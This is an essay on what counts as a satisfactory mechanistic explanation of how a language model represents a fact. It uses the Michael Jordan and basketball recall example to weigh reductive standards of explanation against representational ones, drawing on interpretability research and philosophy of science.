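# What Counts as a Satisfactory Mechanistic Explanation of How a Model Represents a Fact

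## How a language model stores a fact, and two standards for explaining it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers inspect the numbers inside a network and experiment on them. Factual recall is a standard test case. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" it will usually continue with "basketball". A fact here consists of a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

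Researchers disagree about what would explain this. Some think an explanation has to show how the answer arises from parts that do not already contain the fact. Others think it is enough to find an internal state that represents the fact and show that the answer follows from it. Once they have found where "basketball" appears inside the network, the first group still has to explain how it arises, while the second can move on to studying what the network does with it.

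### From the prompt to the answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that treat a text as a row of positions and pass the row through a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words: here roughly "Michael", "Jordan", "plays", "the", "sport" and "of". It swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers known as the token's embedding. From then on each position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, simplified to a single position, layer ℓ performs the step

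*x*(ℓ) = *x*(ℓ−1) + *a*(ℓ) + *m*(ℓ)

where *x* is the residual stream, *a* comes from attention and *m* comes from the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how strongly one position should draw on itself and on every earlier one, then copies over a transformed version of what is there. The MLP layer processes one position at a time, through a layer of neurons:

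*m* = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁(*x* + *a*))

The matrix *W*₁ turns the incoming vector into neuron values, the function σ suppresses the negative ones, and *W*₂ turns the result into a vector that is added to the residual stream. The matrices consist of weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The vectors and neuron values are activations, which the model computes for each input.

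Neither token of the name identifies the sport by itself, since "Michael" begins thousands of names and "Jordan" is also a country. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so "Jordan" is the first position where the model can combine the two. Early attention heads copy information about "Michael" there, and the MLP layers can then respond to the pair. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised version of this step, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that one neuron adds the strengths of a "Michael" signal and a "Jordan" signal, then subtracts 1.5. If both signals are 1, the total is 0.5 and the neuron is active. If one is 1 and the other is 0, the total is −0.5, which σ sets to zero, so the neuron stays inactive for Michael Phelps. The incoming weights thus detect the full name. When the neuron is active, its outgoing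 weights retrieve what is associated with that name by adding a "plays basketball" component to the residual stream, and perhaps a "Chicago Bulls player" component as well.

The model predicts the next token at the last position, "of". Attention heads there copy the sport from the vector at "Jordan". The model then converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

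Geva and colleagues tested this sequence on about 1,200 prompts each in GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights). When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60 per cent. They also converted the vector at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores and measured what share of the top fifty tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". Cancelling the early MLP layers cut this share by about 88 per cent in GPT-2, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. The last step also contributes to the answer. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, some attention layer wrote the answer to the last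 position as its top token, although in those cases the answer ranked only about thousandth on average in the subject's own vector.

Both models are small by today's standards, and Geva and colleagues concede that vocabulary scores only approximate what an intermediate vector contains. Even so, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this outline as the canonical picture, and lists refinements to it. One comes from *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which reports that several mechanisms, each insufficient alone, add up to the right answer.

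The Jordan prompt is an example of such a sum. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" through an 18-layer model that gave "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent. One route ran from "plays" and "sport" to internal features that promote sports in general, including football. Another ran from the name to basketball features, which raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features, as expected if the two routes run in parallel. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out a computation in interpretable steps, as these routes appear to do.

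### Reading and changing activations

Two tools supply most of the evidence about such circuits. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For three sports, a linear probe has three lists of numbers, one per sport. It multiplies each list, entry by entry, by the vector at "Jordan", adds up the products, and picks the sport with the highest total. Using a linear probe, researchers at Google DeepMind could read athletes' sports with about 90 per cent accuracy by layer 6 of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A good score shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

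Researchers address that gap with interventions, in which they change an activation or a weight, let the rest of the model run, and observe the output. Geva and colleagues' blocking of attention is one example. Another is patching, in which a researcher replaces the vector at "Jordan" with the vector at "Ruth" from a prompt about Babe Ruth. If the model now answers "baseball", information about the sport passes through that vector.

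Beckmann's idealised neuron leaves out superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their patterns overlap. Real networks do this rather than reserve a neuron for each person. For example, three directions fit into a two-dimensional plane at 120 degrees to one another. A vector of length 1 along one of them scores 1 on its own direction and −0.5 on each of the others, and a threshold at zero removes the false readings as long as only one feature is active at a time. As a result, individual neurons need not mean anything by themselves. Beckmann points out that the weights can still link a "Michael Jordan" direction to a "plays basketball" direction when both are spread over many neurons. The link then depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to other links.

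### Four questions in one

"How does the model know this?" can mean any of four things, and answering one may not answer the others.

One kind of explanation covers why the model gave a particular answer on a particular occasion. The two routes that Ameisen and colleagues traced do this by showing how the name and the word "sport" together made "basketball" the top answer. They do not explain why the name is linked to basketball features or, because the method holds attention patterns fixed, why the last position attends to "Jordan".

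One question is where the model holds the fact, and the answer differs for weights and activations. The weights hold it at all times, even while the model is processing unrelated text, whereas the activations hold it only while the model is processing the name (Beckmann compares the two to a dispositional belief, which a person has even while asleep, and an occurrent one, which is active now). Within the weights, facts are not neatly localized. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads, too, often encode subject-attribute pairs in their weights. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that are sufficient to process the subject, but that lose the answer if any layer is removed. These sets had about six members on average, counting the embedding, in Llama 3.1 8B and about eight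 in Qwen3 8B. For four facts in five, they found a second set that also worked. The MLP layer also doesn't have to store the fact. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on random associations and found that the subject's embedding already contained all its attributes, and the MLP layer only selected the one that the relation called for.

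On a third reading, the question is what steps the model uses to compute the fact from the name, turning a vector that amounts to "Michael, then Jordan" into one with a basketball component. Knowing that this happens in the early MLP layers locates the computation but doesn't explain its steps.

Finally, the question can be about training. The model saw many sentences about Jordan, and each time it gave the next token too low a probability, the training procedure adjusted the weights to reduce the error. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the general principle that a network will learn to tell two contexts apart if doing so helps it predict what comes next. This explains why the model contains the fact, but not why the weights store it in a particular form, since any arrangement that produced the same predictions would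 have had the same low error.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction in the history of the field, between work on why a model made one particular decision and work on how it solves a general class of problems. It places mechanistic interpretability in the second group. Which sport one athlete plays is hard to fit into that group, because it is a single item and does not obviously belong to any class with a common solution.

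### The two standards

The reductive standard is a demand on explanations of how a model represents a fact: *such an explanation is satisfactory only if it derives the represented fact from parts none of which encodes that fact by itself.*

The representational standard is a permission: *an explanation may cite an internal state that represents the fact, and it is satisfactory if the behaviour follows from that state together with stated assumptions.*

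One standard sets a necessary condition and the other a sufficient one, so a single explanation can meet both. It would derive the basketball component from the name, and then derive the answer from that component. The dispute is about explanations that do only the second step. It is also partly about which question to answer, since the reductive standard fits asking how the model computes the fact, and the representational standard fits asking why the model gave this answer.

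For Jordan, an explanation that meets the representational standard could run as follows. After the early MLP layers, the vector at "Jordan" has a strong component in the "plays basketball" direction. The words "plays the sport of" lead attention heads at the last position to copy a sport from there. The copied component raises the score of "basketball" above that of every other token, so the model outputs "basketball". This explanation makes two assumptions that can be checked, namely that the heads attend to "Jordan" as they normally do and that nothing else in the network outweighs their contribution.

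The standard would be very easy to meet if any activation correlated with a fact counted as representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables behaviour that stays reliable when circumstances vary a little, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The vector at "Jordan" would qualify if the model also names basketball when the question is worded differently, and if patching in a baseball player's vector changes the answer to "baseball".

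Someone who holds the reductive standard can accept all of this and still consider the explanation incomplete, because it starts from a state that already contains the fact. A complete explanation would also cover the earlier step that produces this state. Suppose each MLP neuron responded to a property that many names share, and none of these properties alone determined anyone's sport. An explanation would meet the standard if it showed why the neurons' outputs nevertheless added up to "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "baseball" for Babe Ruth.

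Beckmann's idealised neuron would not meet the reductive standard, although it is as legible as a mechanism can be. One neuron detects the name, and one outgoing weight adds the sport. Given what it connects, that weight is the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, so the explanation has traced the fact to a part that encodes it. A model built this way would be fully transparent and still fail the standard, which means the standard measures something other than how well people can read the network.

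The reductive standard also differs from completeness. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic" and mentions a still stricter proposal, that an explanation must trace an unbroken causal path from the model's input to its output. The circuit with the single Jordan neuron meets that requirement but not the reductive standard. Conversely, the arithmetic of the whole network derives the answer from individual weights, hardly any of which encode the fact, but nobody regards that as an explanation. The reductive standard therefore also needs to require that each part have a describable role. Sharkey and colleagues include this requirement in what they call reverse engineering, which breaks the network into components, describes what each one does, and tests the descriptions. They contrast it with concept-based work, which starts from a human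 concept such as "basketball" and looks for the components that match it. Reverse engineering suits the reductive standard and concept-based work suits the representational one, though a researcher can use either method under either standard.

### Three senses of "encode"

The reductive standard forbids parts that encode the fact, and "encode" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In the weakest sense, a part encodes a fact if someone could infer the fact from it, with whatever outside help they like. Information theory makes this exact. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, measure how much a representation *R* reveals about a property *T* by their mutual information,

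*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. Take a set of athletes split evenly among three sports. Before anyone sees a name, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If each name belongs to one athlete with one sport, the name removes all of it. Anyone holding the right table can go straight from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", so the name already carries the full 1.58 bits.

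A network can lose information about a property as it processes its input, but it cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues apply this principle to BERT, an earlier language model, and conclude that its internal vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, provided that no two sentences produce identical vectors. By the same reasoning, a network with random weights contains as much information about Jordan's sport as a trained one, as long as it produces a different vector for each name.

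In this sense the reductive standard is uninformative, because whether an explanation meets it depends on how one divides the input, not on how the network looks up the sport. If the name "Michael Jordan" counts as one part, no explanation can meet the standard, because every explanation has to start from the name and the name encodes the fact. If "Michael" and "Jordan" count as two parts, neither determines the sport alone, so an explanation meets the standard once it describes how early attention combines them, which happens before the MLP layers have retrieved anything.

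A stronger sense requires that a simple probe can read the fact from the part. This rules out the raw name, or nearly does, because a linear probe has no table of athletes. A fair test uses athletes absent from the probe's training data. A probe that succeeds on them cannot have memorised their sports, so the model must have put the sport in a common format. However, researchers choose what counts as simple. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to measure information should always use the most powerful probe, and that those who prefer simple probes should define ease of extraction.

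Given this sense, the reductive standard requires an explanation of how the MLP layers turn a vector from which a simple probe can hardly read the sport into one from which it can. The boundary is still a matter of degree, because some names' embeddings contain part of the answer before any layer has run. Geva and colleagues applied their count of related tokens to the bare embeddings of subjects' names in GPT-2. The best-scoring token of a name reached 19 per cent on average, compared with nearly half for the vector in later layers.

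The strongest sense requires that the model itself use the fact from that part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes among its principles for the field that information an observer can decode should be distinguished from information that later computation uses. It recommends testing for use by removing or changing the information and checking whether later states change as expected. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that decodability and use can differ in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count. Counting objects is a different task from recalling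 facts, so these results don't show how often decodability and use differ in cases like Jordan's.

Hu and colleagues warn that showing that a part is causally relevant does not establish what the part does. For example, deleting an attention head that carries "Michael" over to "Jordan" may well destroy the answer, even though the head contains nothing about basketball. Someone relying on deletion alone would wrongly conclude that the head encodes the fact. Patching in a baseball player's vector and getting "baseball" is better evidence, because the change in the output matches the content of the patched vector.

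Hochman and colleagues found backup routes in the model. They could make it retrieve a fact through deeper layers that it does not ordinarily need, but they leave open whether it ever uses those layers to retrieve facts when nobody intervenes. Such a layer encodes the fact only if "uses" covers what the model does when its primary route is blocked, and not just what it does in a normal run. Whether an explanation built from these layers meets the reductive standard could therefore depend on how the experiment is described.

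## The case for explaining a fact by parts that do not contain it

The main argument for the reductive standard is that other explanations are circular. It draws on a comedy about doctors, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of science.

1. An explanation must not take for granted what it sets out to explain.
2. If a part of the model encodes a fact by itself, then citing that part to explain how the model represents the fact takes the representation for granted.
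3. Deducing the model's answer from that part does not break the circle, because deduction alone does not explain.
4. Explanations have to stop somewhere, but they may stop only at parts that no longer raise the original question.

If all of this is right, a satisfactory explanation has to end in parts none of which encodes the fact. The sentence "the model says 'basketball' because it has a basketball-for-Jordan state" is a good test case because it seems to break every rule.

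### Opium's power to cause sleep

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree is asked why opium puts people to sleep. He replies that it contains a dormitive virtue, and the chorus applauds. A "dormitive virtue" is a power to cause sleep, so he has said that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

According to *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975), to call sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Most things would not, so some special fact about sugar must be responsible, and an explanation has to supply that fact. Naming a power indicates that such a fact exists but doesn't identify it. Attributing sleep to a power of opium does, however, place the cause in the opium and not, for instance, in the patient's expectation of falling asleep.

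The Jordan sentence is just as empty if "a basketball-for-Jordan state" means whatever makes the model answer "basketball" when asked about Jordan. If the phrase means a component of the vector at "Jordan", the sentence has content because it could be false. The sport might be missing from that vector, and attention heads might supply it later, as seems to happen in many of Geva and colleagues' GPT-2 prompts. The rule against circular explanation is sound, but it applies only to the first reading.

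### Little men and smaller abilities

The case against explaining a fact by parts that already encode it is based on an older objection to explaining an ability by something inside the head that has the same ability. If we say that a person sees because a little man, or homunculus, watches a screen inside the skull, we still have to explain how the little man sees, and putting a second little man inside him raises the same question again.

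Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting rules. People can also consult a rule well or badly, so each consultation would require an earlier one, without end. Jerry Fodor replied in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), where he imagines a little man who ties shoes by looking up the instructions and passing on orders. Fodor argues that this story avoids the regress if the instructions eventually break down into elementary operations that the nervous system performs without further instructions. Daniel Dennett argued more generally in *Brainstorms* (1978) that explanations can use such little men as long as each is less capable than the one whose work it helps to explain, since the series then ends in workers so simple that a machine could replace them.

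Beckmann's idealised Jordan neuron easily meets Dennett's condition, because it computes one small sum while the whole model recalls facts about thousands of people. There is also no regress, since nothing inside the neuron has to read or understand anything. The neuron duplicates a content, so it escapes the objection to little men, which concerns parts that duplicate an ability. It meets the condition less well if the ability in question is the narrow one of supplying "basketball" for Jordan, because that is all the neuron does and its task is hardly smaller than the model's. Whether citing the neuron begs the question therefore depends on whether one wants to explain how the model recalls facts in general or how it recalls this one.

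Cummins, who credits Fodor with the clearest statement of this strategy in psychology, turned the idea into a rough measure. To analyse a capacity is to show that it results from other capacities exercised in an organised way. An assembly line can make a product because each station can perform one task and the tasks follow a set order. The simpler capacities may also belong to the system as a whole, as when someone who knows nothing about cooking bakes a cake by following a recipe. *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* therefore separates the question of which other capacities of the whole system underlie a capacity from the question of what the system is made of, and the reductive standard requires an answer about parts.

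Ideally, the analysis continues until the remaining capacities fall directly under general laws, as when Archimedes' principle explains why a light object rises in water. According to Cummins, an analysis is interesting roughly in proportion to how much less sophisticated the analysing capacities are than the analysed one, how different they are in type, and how complex the organisation connecting them is. A good example is a computer, which turns the capacity to store ones and zeros into the capacity to solve logic problems. Cummins's bad example is the noise of the circulatory system. Each part makes its own sound, the sounds combine, and the heartbeat makes the total throb. This is true, but it explains a noise by smaller noises, and the organisation is little more than addition.

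The single-neuron explanation resembles the bad example. It divides the capacity to get from "Jordan" to "basketball" into a chain of two steps, detecting the name and adding the sport. Detecting the name is a different kind of task from the original, but adding the sport is nearly the same task.

In an invented network, by contrast, three neurons vote on a player's sport, each for basketball when it is active and for baseball when it is not. Michael Jordan activates the first two and Babe Ruth only the third, so both get the right sport by two votes to one. Other basketball players activate the other two possible pairs, and other baseball players activate only the first neuron or only the second. Each neuron is then active for some players of both sports and inactive for others of both, so no single neuron determines any player's sport. An explanation by votes does better on Cummins's measure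 because it depends partly on how the votes combine.

For Cummins, whether an analysis is worth giving is a matter of degree. In the poor cases, one could appeal to general laws instead "without significant loss". On this view, the explanation by a single neuron is dull, but that does not make it circular or false. If a network stores each fact separately, a dull explanation may be the only correct one.

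### Deduction, circles and shadows

Under the representational standard, the behaviour must follow from the cited state and stated assumptions. This is close to the deductive model of explanation, which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) set out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their model, an explanation is an argument whose premises are true and testable, include a general law that the argument needs, and logically entail the description of the event. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the heat reaches the glass before the mercury entail both movements.

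The explanation of the Jordan answer has the same form:

- Regularity: whenever the vector at an athlete's name has a strong component for a sport and the prompt asks for the sport, the model names that sport.
- Particular conditions: the vector at "Jordan" has a strong basketball component, and the prompt asks for the sport.
- Conclusion: the model says "basketball".

A regularity in one trained network is hardly a law of nature, but it plays the law's part in the argument.

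Hempel and Oppenheim saw that an argument of this form could be circular, and they tried to exclude circular arguments by logic alone. Complete self-explanation seemed easy to exclude. The law of gravitation and the statement "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" together entail that Mary is blonde, but the statement about Mary entails this without the law. They therefore required that the conclusion not follow from the particular conditions alone.

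Partial overlap is another matter. Take the law that everything with property *P* has property *Q*, and the condition that *a* has *P*. Together they explain why *a* has *Q*, and nobody would object. In logic, however, the condition *Pa* is equivalent to

(*Pa* or *Qa*) and (*Pa* or not *Qa*)

while the conclusion *Qa* is equivalent to

(*Pa* or *Qa*) and (not *Pa* or *Qa*).

The particular condition and the conclusion both contain "*Pa* or *Qa*", so part of the conclusion explains itself, and the rest follows from the law alone. Hempel and Oppenheim state a theorem that every explanation of a particular event divides this way, unless its particular conditions are unnecessary. They decided against banning such overlap because a ban would rule out almost everything that people call an explanation. The reductive standard therefore needs a narrower rule about what the parts of a model represent,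 because it can't rest on a general rule that premises must share no content with the conclusion.

The ban on complete self-explanation still left a loophole. The law that all metals conduct heat implies the tower statement, "If the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat." Suppose the particular condition is "If the tower statement is true, Mount Everest is snowcapped." In formal logic, this conditional is true because Everest is snowcapped. The law and the condition together entail that Everest is snowcapped, though neither does alone, so a law about metals seems to explain the snow. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed that, given the law, nobody can verify the condition without verifying that Everest is snowcapped. They therefore required that some possible set of simple observations, compatible with the law, would establish the condition without establishing the conclusion.

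Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1961 that this requirement fails too. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), the philosopher Wesley Salmon works through an example in which the law "everyone is imperfect" leads to an explanation of why Hempel is male.

- The law implies a weaker law: for any two people, either the first is imperfect or, if the second is a philosopher, the second is male.
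- The particular condition is "if Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male". It is true because Hempel is male.
- Apply the weaker law to Quine and Hempel. If Quine is imperfect, the condition makes Hempel male. If Quine is perfect, the weaker law makes Hempel male if he is a philosopher, and the condition makes him male if he is not.

Hempel is male in every case, and the added requirement does not block the argument. One could verify the condition by observing that Quine is perfect and that Hempel is a philosopher. The "if" clause would then be false and the whole conditional true, although these two observations alone don't entail that Hempel is male. The argument uses the weaker law because it allows for a perfect Quine, which the original law excludes.

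In *Explanation Revisited* (1961), Kaplan traced the fault to the word "possible". The observations that establish the condition have to be true, and Quine was not perfect. His repair requires the particular conditions to be a conjunction of true simple statements that do not entail the conclusion by themselves. Jaegwon Kim proposed another repair in 1963, but *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970) shows that a very similar trick defeats it. Salmon still considers the defects technical and fixable.

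If the regularity about attention counts as a law, the explanation that cites a basketball component satisfies Kaplan's version. Researchers can measure the component directly, and its presence entails nothing about the output without a further premise about how the rest of the network behaves. The useful idea behind all these repairs is that one should be able to establish the premise without first establishing the conclusion. Someone whose only evidence for the state is that the model said "basketball" has not established the premise independently.

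A deduction can be non-circular and still fail to explain its conclusion. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole on level ground casts a ten-metre shadow. The pole's height, the sun's position and the law that light travels in straight lines entail the shadow's length. But the shadow's length, the sun's position and the same law also entail the pole's height, and few people would accept that the shadow explains the height. In the chapter *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon credits this example to Sylvain Bromberger and attributes the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. A falling barometer likewise lets one predict a storm without explaining it, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

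Similar mistakes are possible with a network. A researcher who knows the circuit could infer from the output "basketball" that the vector at "Jordan" had a basketball component, but the output did not cause that component. A probe might also find the sport at a position that no later step uses. What the probe found would then correlate with the answer without causing it, as a barometer reading correlates with a storm. The representational standard therefore needs a causal condition, of the kind that Yetman includes in the definition of a representation and that researchers test by intervention.

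However, the example does not favour the reductive standard. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow even if nobody knows why the pole is ten metres tall. Similarly, a basketball component can explain the model's answer even if nobody has yet explained the component itself.

### Where mechanisms stop

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver made causation central to their account of explanation in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from starting conditions to an end state. When one neuron signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors on the other side. Each of these components has a mechanism of its own, so descriptions of mechanisms nest inside one another. In practice, the nesting ends at components that a field accepts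 as fundamental, or at least as unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and ions, and leave the particles inside atoms to physicists.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this literature to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels, that no level has a special claim to the word "mechanistic", and that a lower level need not be more important or more real than a higher one. They therefore object to trying to carve a network at its joints, which assumes that there is one correct way to divide it. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They also classify explanations in terms of features as representational, and hold that such explanations can be mechanistic too.

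A stricter definition comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it has four properties:

- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, as opposed to a larger system of prompts and tools built around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
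- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could refute.

They add that a good explanation is faithful to the model at every stage, meaning that the intermediate values it predicts closely match the model's activations. An explanation can predict every output correctly and still fail this requirement if the model reaches those outputs by different steps.

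Under this definition, an explanation of the whole path from prompt to answer cannot start from a finished basketball component. But the definition allows Beckmann's neuron, because it doesn't limit what a part may contain. The demand for an unbroken causal path that Saphra and Wiegreffe mention allows it too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system may need a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer a model.

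These accounts support the claim that explanations have to stop somewhere, but not that they may stop only at parts that do not contain the fact. Biologists explain how a cell makes a particular protein by citing a gene whose sequence already specifies the order of the amino acids, and nobody calls this circular. A supporter of the reductive standard could answer that biologists went on to discover a code in which three letters of DNA stand for one amino acid, and that all known organisms use this code with small variations. If networks had a comparable code for facts, anyone who stopped at "this part encodes basketball" would miss it.

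That is a good reason to keep looking, but only if such a code exists. Researchers have not agreed on a bottom level of explanation that would settle the matter in advance, and they disagree even about whether an explanation may stop at a regularity the model learned from its data.

### When citing the state is informative

Opium contains morphine, which puts people to sleep. The pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine in the early nineteenth century, and chemists could then weigh it and administer it on its own. It also relieves pain and slows breathing. "Opium causes sleep because it contains morphine" was therefore informative long before the 1970s, when researchers identified the receptors morphine acts on. Citing a basketball-for-Jordan state can be informative for the same reasons, if researchers can find the state without relying on the model's answer and if the state has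 effects beyond that answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make these conditions concrete with three tests for representation, adopted from earlier work by Harding. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations, removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and patching in activations from elsewhere must be able to make the model misrepresent its input. For Jordan, a researcher could apply a probe trained on other athletes before looking at the model's answer. Unlike a state defined as whatever produces the answer, a measured component could fail any of these tests.

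To compare explanations by how much they cover, the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines a quantity called co-explanation. It measures how well an explanation *E* accounts for several observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each separately:

CoEx(*E*) = log [ *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) / ( *P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *E*) ) ]

Suppose a model correctly names both Jordan's sport and the league he played in. One explanation posits a single state that is present with probability ½. If it is present, the model gets both answers right, and otherwise it gets both wrong. Each answer is then correct with probability ½, and so is the pair. Dividing the pair's probability by the product of the individual probabilities gives ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and the base-2 logarithm of this ratio gives a co-explanation of one bit. A rival explanation posits a separate power, or dormitive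 virtue, for each answer, each present independently with probability ½. The pair then has probability ¼, so the ratio is 1 and the co-explanation is zero, which means that positing a new power for every answer gains nothing on this measure.

The same paper also lists fruitfulness as a virtue, meaning the probability that an explanation gives to observations made after it was proposed. The single-state explanation predicts that patching in a baseball player's vector will change both answers at once, which researchers can check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an appeal to general laws as one virtue among several and do not require explanations to follow the deductive model.

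A supporter of the reductive standard can accept all of this and reply that the state explains the model's answers, but the question was how the model represents the fact. The same tests, however, could also show that the Jordan neuron explains the representation. Researchers could identify the neuron from its incoming weights, without looking at the vector it helps to produce. They could then switch it on while the model reads a different name and check whether a basketball component appears. The neuron is distinct from the component and causes it, so explaining the component by the neuron is not circular, even though both encode the fact. The remaining objection is Cummins's, that the explanation closes only a small gap. Anyone who requires an explanation to close a larger gap needs a separate reason to think that the network contains one.

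## The case for explaining behaviour by what the model internally represents

People explain one another's behaviour without knowing what happens in anyone's brain. If a friend leaves the house with an umbrella, we can usually explain it by saying that she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. The case for the representational standard builds on the success of such explanations. Its supporters think language models have states similar enough to beliefs and goals for the same method to work, and that a description of circuits alone would miss something.

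### Beliefs, goals and a log of both

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. A proposition is something true or false that a sentence can express, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability of 0.8.

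Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, features for Jordan and for basketball could both be active while a model reads "Michael Jordan's dentist hates basketball". Knowing the complete proposition is not enough either, because behaviour also depends on the system's attitude to it. A system that represents "lenders often refuse loans to a certain group" as a belief about the world would behave very differently from one that represents it as a goal.

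Many people doubt that AI systems have minds, and therefore that they have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. In this weaker sense, a model believes that Jordan played basketball if it has a state that functions as such a belief in producing its behaviour.

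The project continues a programme in philosophy called radical interpretation. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, and have to work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson's 1973 version allowed the interpreter only evidence from behaviour. For a neural network, Chalmers starts from the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and training history, and relevant facts about the environment. Researchers can have nearly all of this information for a network, whereas nobody has such complete records of a human brain.

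The aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. Chalmers gives a short example for a chess player: the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An ideal log would also show which earlier attitudes were the reasons for each attitude, and which mechanisms were responsible.

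No existing method produces such a log. Researchers have to train a separate standard probe for each proposition, using examples whose truth they already know. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate activations into short lists drawn from millions of features, can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but they don't show how the concepts combine. Chalmers sees a partial solution in a method by Feng and colleagues (2024). It uses one probe for names, another for countries, and a third that detects which name the model has bound to which country, then combines their outputs into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

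In principle, one could predict everything a network will do from its arithmetic alone. Chalmers replies that such a prediction may be too complicated for people to follow, doesn't tell them why the system acted, and can miss generalisations. For example, the two models that Hochman and colleagues studied process a subject through different sets of layers. But if both models believe that Jordan played basketball, we can expect both to name the sport, deny that he was a professional swimmer, and suggest a basketball as a present for one of his fans. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, and thinks that most things have several good explanations. His view, like the representational standard, therefore permits explaining behaviour by attitudes without ruling out other kinds of explanation.

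### From the belief to the answer

The claim that a model believes Jordan played basketball does not by itself entail anything about what the model will say, so an explanation needs further premises to meet the representational standard. Chalmers and Beckmann both place dispositional beliefs in the weights and occurrent beliefs in the activations. A dispositional belief about Jordan cannot explain a particular answer until something activates it.

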